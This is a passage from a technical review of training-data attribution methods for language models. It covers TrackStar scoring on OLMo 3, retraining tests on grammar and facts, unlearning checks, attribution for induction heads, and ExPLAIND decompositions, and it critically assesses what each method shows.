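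The training runs also differ in length. Wang and colleagues trained on about a hundredth as much text as was used to train the Pythia models that Nishida and colleagues studied. Wang and colleagues' whole run covers as much text as roughly the first 1,400 steps of a Pythia run, so "the middle of training" refers to very different amounts of learning in the two studies.

How to measure a training example's effect should depend on the outcome of interest. Estimating its effect on the finished model requires following the change it made to the weights through the later training steps. To explain how the model acquired an ability, it makes more sense to measure the effect around when the ability appeared. *MathaMAGICal* did this for arithmetic, using 100-step windows, and predicted the loss accurately.

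A single total for the run can hide such effects because contributions with opposite signs cancel, as they can in TracIn. Lee and colleagues point out that the total may still accurately estimate the overall effect. But it cannot show that the example helped the model at one stage and hindered it at another.

One can also test timing directly by training on the same examples in a different order. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small networks eight items to classify, six that followed a simple rule and two exceptions. Every network trained for 240 steps, with the same total number of exposures to each item. When the exceptions came mostly late, 51% of the networks learned both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 41% when the mixture was constant and 29% when the exceptions came mostly early. The difference between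 late and early is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between late and mixed could be.

One possible reason is that later training on the rule gradually undid what the networks had learned from early exceptions. Another, which Rubruck and colleagues suggest, is that a network that has learned a simple rule tends to ignore features the rule doesn't need, and a concentrated series of exceptions helps it use them again. Networks that started out ignoring more of these features gained more from seeing the exceptions late, which supports this explanation but does not rule out the first.

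## Tracing the abilities and inner parts of language models to examples

Rubruck and colleagues' networks had eight items to learn. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the training data of an open language model, OLMo 3. This data contains about 1.26 billion different documents. Because such a model trains on most documents only once or a few times, retraining it without one of them would mostly measure the noise between runs.

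People usually ask why an image classifier gave a photograph a certain label, but with a language model they want to know where it learned an ability such as grammar or social reasoning. No single loss captures such an ability, so researchers have to substitute something they can measure, such as a set of test questions or the behavior of one part of the network. The ranking of training texts by influence depends on which substitute they choose.

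### From a billion texts to a ranking

Most studies narrow down the candidates, compress their gradients, score them against the queries and then combine the scores into groups.

Researchers have to narrow the set of texts they score because scoring a text requires its gradient, which takes about as much computation as training on it. They can sample texts at random, take equal numbers from each category, or run a keyword search. A keyword search takes little computation, but it misses influential texts that share no words with the query.

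A gradient of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 has one entry per weight, so storing gradients for 5.68 million documents at four bytes per entry would take about 159 petabytes. A random projection compresses each gradient to 10,000 numbers, which reduces the total to 227 gigabytes, small enough to store.

For the scores, many researchers use TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper. With $P$ for the projection and $R$ for a matrix that records how the compressed gradients vary together, the score is

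$$\tilde g = R^{-1/2}Pg, \qquad \text{score}(z,q) = \frac{\tilde g_z\cdot \tilde g_q}{\lVert \tilde g_z\rVert\,\lVert \tilde g_q\rVert}$$

The matrix replaces the Hessian. Dividing by the lengths of the adjusted gradients prevents a few texts with huge gradients from ranking highest for every query, but it also discards the size of each text's gradient. If the query's adjusted gradient is (1, 0), texts with adjusted gradients (10, 0) and (0.1, 0) both score 1, although the first gradient is a hundred times as long. TrackStar scores therefore rank texts by gradient direction and don't estimate the leave-one-out effect.

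Averaging the scores of 10,000 texts shrinks independent errors by a factor of 100, but it does not reduce an error that all the texts in a group share.

### Abstract patterns and stated facts

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) examined the training texts ranked most influential for models with up to 52 billion weights. For the smallest model, these texts often repeated phrases from the query. For the largest, they more often shared its theme. Word order still mattered a great deal, and a text had almost no influence if the answer came before the words of the question.

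Ruis and colleagues asked in 2024 whether models solve reasoning problems by retrieving answers they have seen. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that a text with the answer was among the 500 most influential for only 30–55% of factual questions. For reasoning problems, the answer rarely appeared in those texts. A document that was influential for one reasoning problem tended to be influential for others of the same type, and many of the top documents demonstrated a method in formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues called this procedural knowledge. Their result is about kinds of documents and does not show that the model needed any particular one.

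Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search. BM25 was better at finding texts that state a given fact. But one further training step on TrackStar's top-ranked texts raised the model's probability of the right answer more than a step on BM25's did. So the texts that help a model recall a fact may not be the ones that state it. This test deals with one text at a time, but it measures how another exposure would change the finished model, not how the original exposure changed it during training.

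### A test with known answers

In all these studies, someone had to judge afterwards whether a top-ranked text was relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues instead controlled which texts could have taught the model a given property. They trained two models from the same initial weights, one on all the data and the other on the data without any sentence that had the property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether the top-ranked sentences had the property.

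The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Four of the properties were grammatical, and an automatic parser found the sentences to remove. The others were facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. For these, the filter removed every sentence with both names, and any sentence with only one of them unless that name was very common.

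Each query had a wrong version, and a sentence's score was its influence on the right version minus its influence on the wrong one. The table gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property, for the best of three methods and the models with the most training data.

| Property | Right and wrong versions | Best share of the top ten | Keyword search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
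| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About the same |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Lower |

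Even 26% is far above chance for facts, since a sentence drawn at random from the five million candidates would almost never contain both names. The keyword search scored perfectly on reflexives, but this test was easy for it because "himself" and "herself" are the only words that differ between the two versions.

Comparing the right and wrong versions also makes the task easier than real tracing, where there is no matching wrong answer. Using only the right version gave much the same rankings for facts, "there" and word order, but was not enough for negation and reflexives.

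The three methods differed mainly in how they handled curvature. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest. Models trained on less data gave clearly better results for reflexives, but the amount of data made only a modest difference for the other grammatical properties.

Many of the sentences without the property were still related to it. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help the model link the pronoun to the boy. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which Sindlinger and colleagues cite, tested such sentences by retraining without the most influential ones. Removing these as a group lowered accuracy on grammar more than removing the same number at random.

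For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This looks like a side effect of the scoring, because dividing by the gradient's length gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

The evidence is weaker for facts than for grammar because filtering hardly removed the facts. The Wikipedia model got 20.5% of the 3,221 facts supported by its data right, and the filtered model scored 3.2 percentage points lower, a net loss of about 103 facts. But 261 facts went from right to wrong, so about 158 must have gone from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between answers. For example, removing "Warsaw" makes it easier to pick "Prague" as the Czech capital. Ordinary variation between runs could also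 have contributed, since the two models saw their data in different orders and each was trained with only one seed. In that case, some of the 261 losses did not depend on the removed sentences either, and the methods had no right answer to find for those facts.

The shares in the table describe single sentences, in that each one either has the property or lacks it. But the retraining removed all the sentences with the property at once, so it shows that the model learned the property from these sentences as a set, but does not measure what any one of them contributed.

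### Where social reasoning comes from

Matlin and colleagues considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they used only group averages. An automatic classifier had sorted the training data of OLMo 3 by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 groups such as "literature, customer support". They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, scored them with TrackStar and averaged each group's scores. The study took about 37,000 hours of processor time on H200 AI chips.

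The queries came from four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions that require reasoning. The other two, from the exam collection MMLU, test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. Across the 576 groups, SocialIQA's averages correlated at most 0.22 with those of any other test, while the other three tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Literature was a helpful topic for SocialIQA but one of the most harmful for the other three.

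This map shows the average effect per document. The largest group in the full data is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a group with a high average but few documents may have contributed little to the model's ability.

Documents in the most extreme group, literature in the format of customer support, average only 245 words, while the whole sample averages about 1,850 tokens per document. If short texts get inflated scores here too, as they did for Sindlinger and colleagues, the method could partly explain why this group stands out. Length alone would not explain why the group's average is positive for SocialIQA and negative for the other three tests.

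To check the map, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains a finished model to get worse on chosen documents. For each of the 24 topics, they made the model unlearn either the highest-scoring documents or random ones from the same topic, with three seeds each. The last two columns show how much more accuracy the model lost from unlearning the highest-scoring documents than from unlearning the random ones.

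| Test | Score of "literature, customer support", in standard deviations | Extra loss of accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +16.0 | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | −5.8 | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | −7.3 | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.9 | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only the SocialIQA result clearly supports the scores. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the supposedly influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones.

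Unlearning changes the finished model's weights to raise the loss on the chosen documents. By the inner-product rule, this also raises the loss on any query whose gradient points the same way, whether or not the model ever trained on those documents. It therefore doesn't test what would happen if one deleted the data, although Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) presents it that way. The SocialIQA result shows that the scores can predict how the finished model reacts to a change in its weights, but it is much weaker evidence of where the ability came from.

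Deleting data and retraining can give quite different results from unlearning. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a retraining test on fine-tuning data that used several methods to pick the documents behind a broad behavior. Removing the chosen documents often worked worse than removing random ones. Most of the listed methods do not use gradients, so the result does not refute TrackStar, but it is a good reason not to treat unlearning as a substitute for retraining.

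Matlin and colleagues also repeated the analysis on two other open models with different training data. Unlearning was again selective, but the map of helpful groups differed. The study does not show that any individual document caused anything, and they do not claim that it does.

### Texts that speed up an attention head

A test score depends on the whole network, but researchers can also trace which texts formed a particular part of it. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this for attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They focused mainly on induction heads, which complete repeated patterns such as the second "Ada Lovelace" in a passage.

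The method changes the influence function in two places. It replaces the loss on a query with a measure $f$ of how well the head does its job, and it uses only the head's own weights, $h$:

$$\text{score}(z) = -\nabla_h f\cdot H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_h \ell(z)$$

For an induction head, $f$ measures how much the head raises the model's score for the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. If $z$ has a positive score, giving it more weight in training should strengthen the head.

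The experiments used Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. In the smallest, the head forms between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and Chen and colleagues scored all 1,024,000 sequences from that stretch. They then retrained the model, either ignoring the gradients of the 100,000 highest-scoring sequences or inserting extra copies of those sequences just before the stretch began. Ignoring the gradients delayed the head, and the extra copies made it form sooner. Doing the same with random sequences had little effect. The results were similar at the other sizes and for a second type of head, which attends to the previous token.

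Chen and colleagues describe the selected sequences as necessary for the head to develop, but their other results contradict this. The heads ended up about equally strong with or without the interventions. The head still grew noticeably stronger when training left out a random 95% of the sequences in the stretch. High-scoring sequences from other stages of training also worked in place of the originals. The selected texts affect how soon the head forms, and many other texts can have the same effect.

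Most of these texts were highly repetitive: XML files, LaTeX, program code, and strings of gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 sequences and write programs to generate new text from them. Adding this artificial text raised the head's score by 10–16% at all four model sizes. For the largest model, patterns from the smallest model worked better than its own (9.8% versus 2.6%). Since the generated text contains none of the original passages, the effect must come from the structure of the text.

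Chen and colleagues found that the high-scoring sequences had a stronger effect than control sequences matched for subject, variety, and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the scores contain more information than a count of repetitions.

The extra copies also improved the model's use of context, measured by how much lower its loss was late in a passage than near the start. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads produce the improvement. But repetitive text could improve other parts of the network directly, and they acknowledge that there could be hidden common causes.

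Restricting the calculation to one head leaves out any effect that a text has through earlier layers. It can also miss changes in other heads. In the model with 160 million weights, an intervention weakened some heads and strengthened others, so the change in one head was a poor guide to the network's ability to copy.

All the interventions changed tens of thousands of sequences together, so they give no evidence that leaving out only the top-ranked sequence would make any difference. A list of top-ranked sequences is still useful for finding out what kind of text leads an attention head to form.

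### Splitting an output by example, weight and step

Mechanistic data attribution requires choosing a part of the network in advance. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, divide a model's output among all its weights, all the training examples and all the steps at once. The method follows the output for a query from the initial weights to the final ones. At each step, every weight moves a little, and the output changes by the movement times the output's slope in that weight. The slope itself changes during the step, so the method averages it along the way:

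$$f_{w_T}(q) = f_{w_0}(q) + \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{z} \bar s_{t,i}(q)\,\delta_{t,i}(z) \;+\; \text{weight decay}$$

Here $\bar s_{t,i}(q)$ is the average slope for weight $i$ during step $t$, and $\delta_{t,i}(z)$ is the part of that weight's movement due to example $z$. The last term accounts for AdamW's weight decay. An example keeps contributing after its own batch because AdamW uses running averages of past gradients. The method treats AdamW's scaling of each step as given, although that scaling depends on all the examples.

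The two-weight model illustrates the terms. It is trained with a learning rate of 0.1, first on example A, (1, 0), and then on example B, (1, 1), both with target 1. The table breaks down its final output for the query (1, 1).

| Example | Through the first weight | Through the second weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

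The parts add up exactly to the output of 0.28. Training without A gives an output of 0.20, so removing A lowers the output by 0.08, although the decomposition attributes 0.10 to A. The two figures differ because the model's error on B is larger without A, so training on B changes the output more. The decomposition describes only the run that took place and doesn't include how later steps would have changed without A.

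Computing the average slope requires gradients at many points within each step. With 100 points per step, the sums reproduced every classification made by three small networks. With 10, they reproduced 75% of the classifications made by a network that adds numbers.

This accuracy did not carry over to predicting the results of retraining. For a network that tells cats from dogs, Eichin and colleagues report an LDS of 0.06, about the same as TracIn's 0.05. On handwritten digits, the method did best of the three they compared when each retraining left out a thousandth of the data, about five images. They say that the scores are not causal.

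In small networks, researchers can track the influence of each example separately. Eichin and colleagues trained a network on 4,000 sums of two numbers, where the result starts again from zero after 112, like the hours on a clock. The network first memorized the sums and only later learned to solve new ones. As it learned to do so, the influence of training sums on test sums began to repeat in step with this cycle. This pattern is made up of scores for single pairs of sums, but it describes how the network organized numbers, and the researchers did not remove any sums to see what changed.

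EuroLLM, a multilingual model, has 1.7 billion weights, too many to store a score for every weight, example and step. Eichin and colleagues instead used 37 public checkpoints. At each one, they trained the model for one step on a new batch of 3,072 sequences in 35 languages, then divided the resulting change in loss on other text among the layers.

Eichin and colleagues found two phases in training. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. These changes came first in the layers near the input and then in those near the output. After that, the attention layers contributed more, as did layers in the middle and lower parts of the network. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model first builds representations of words and later learns to combine information across a passage, but they did not test this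 explanation.

The parts again added up almost perfectly to the change in loss. This confirms the arithmetic for the 37 simulated steps, but not how well those steps represent the thousands of real steps between checkpoints. The calculation also summed the gradients of all 3,072 sequences before dividing up the change, so the two phases describe which layers learned from typical data at each stage, not what any single text contributed. Measuring that would require keeping the sequences separate, then retraining without some of them to test whether their scores predict the effect of removing them.
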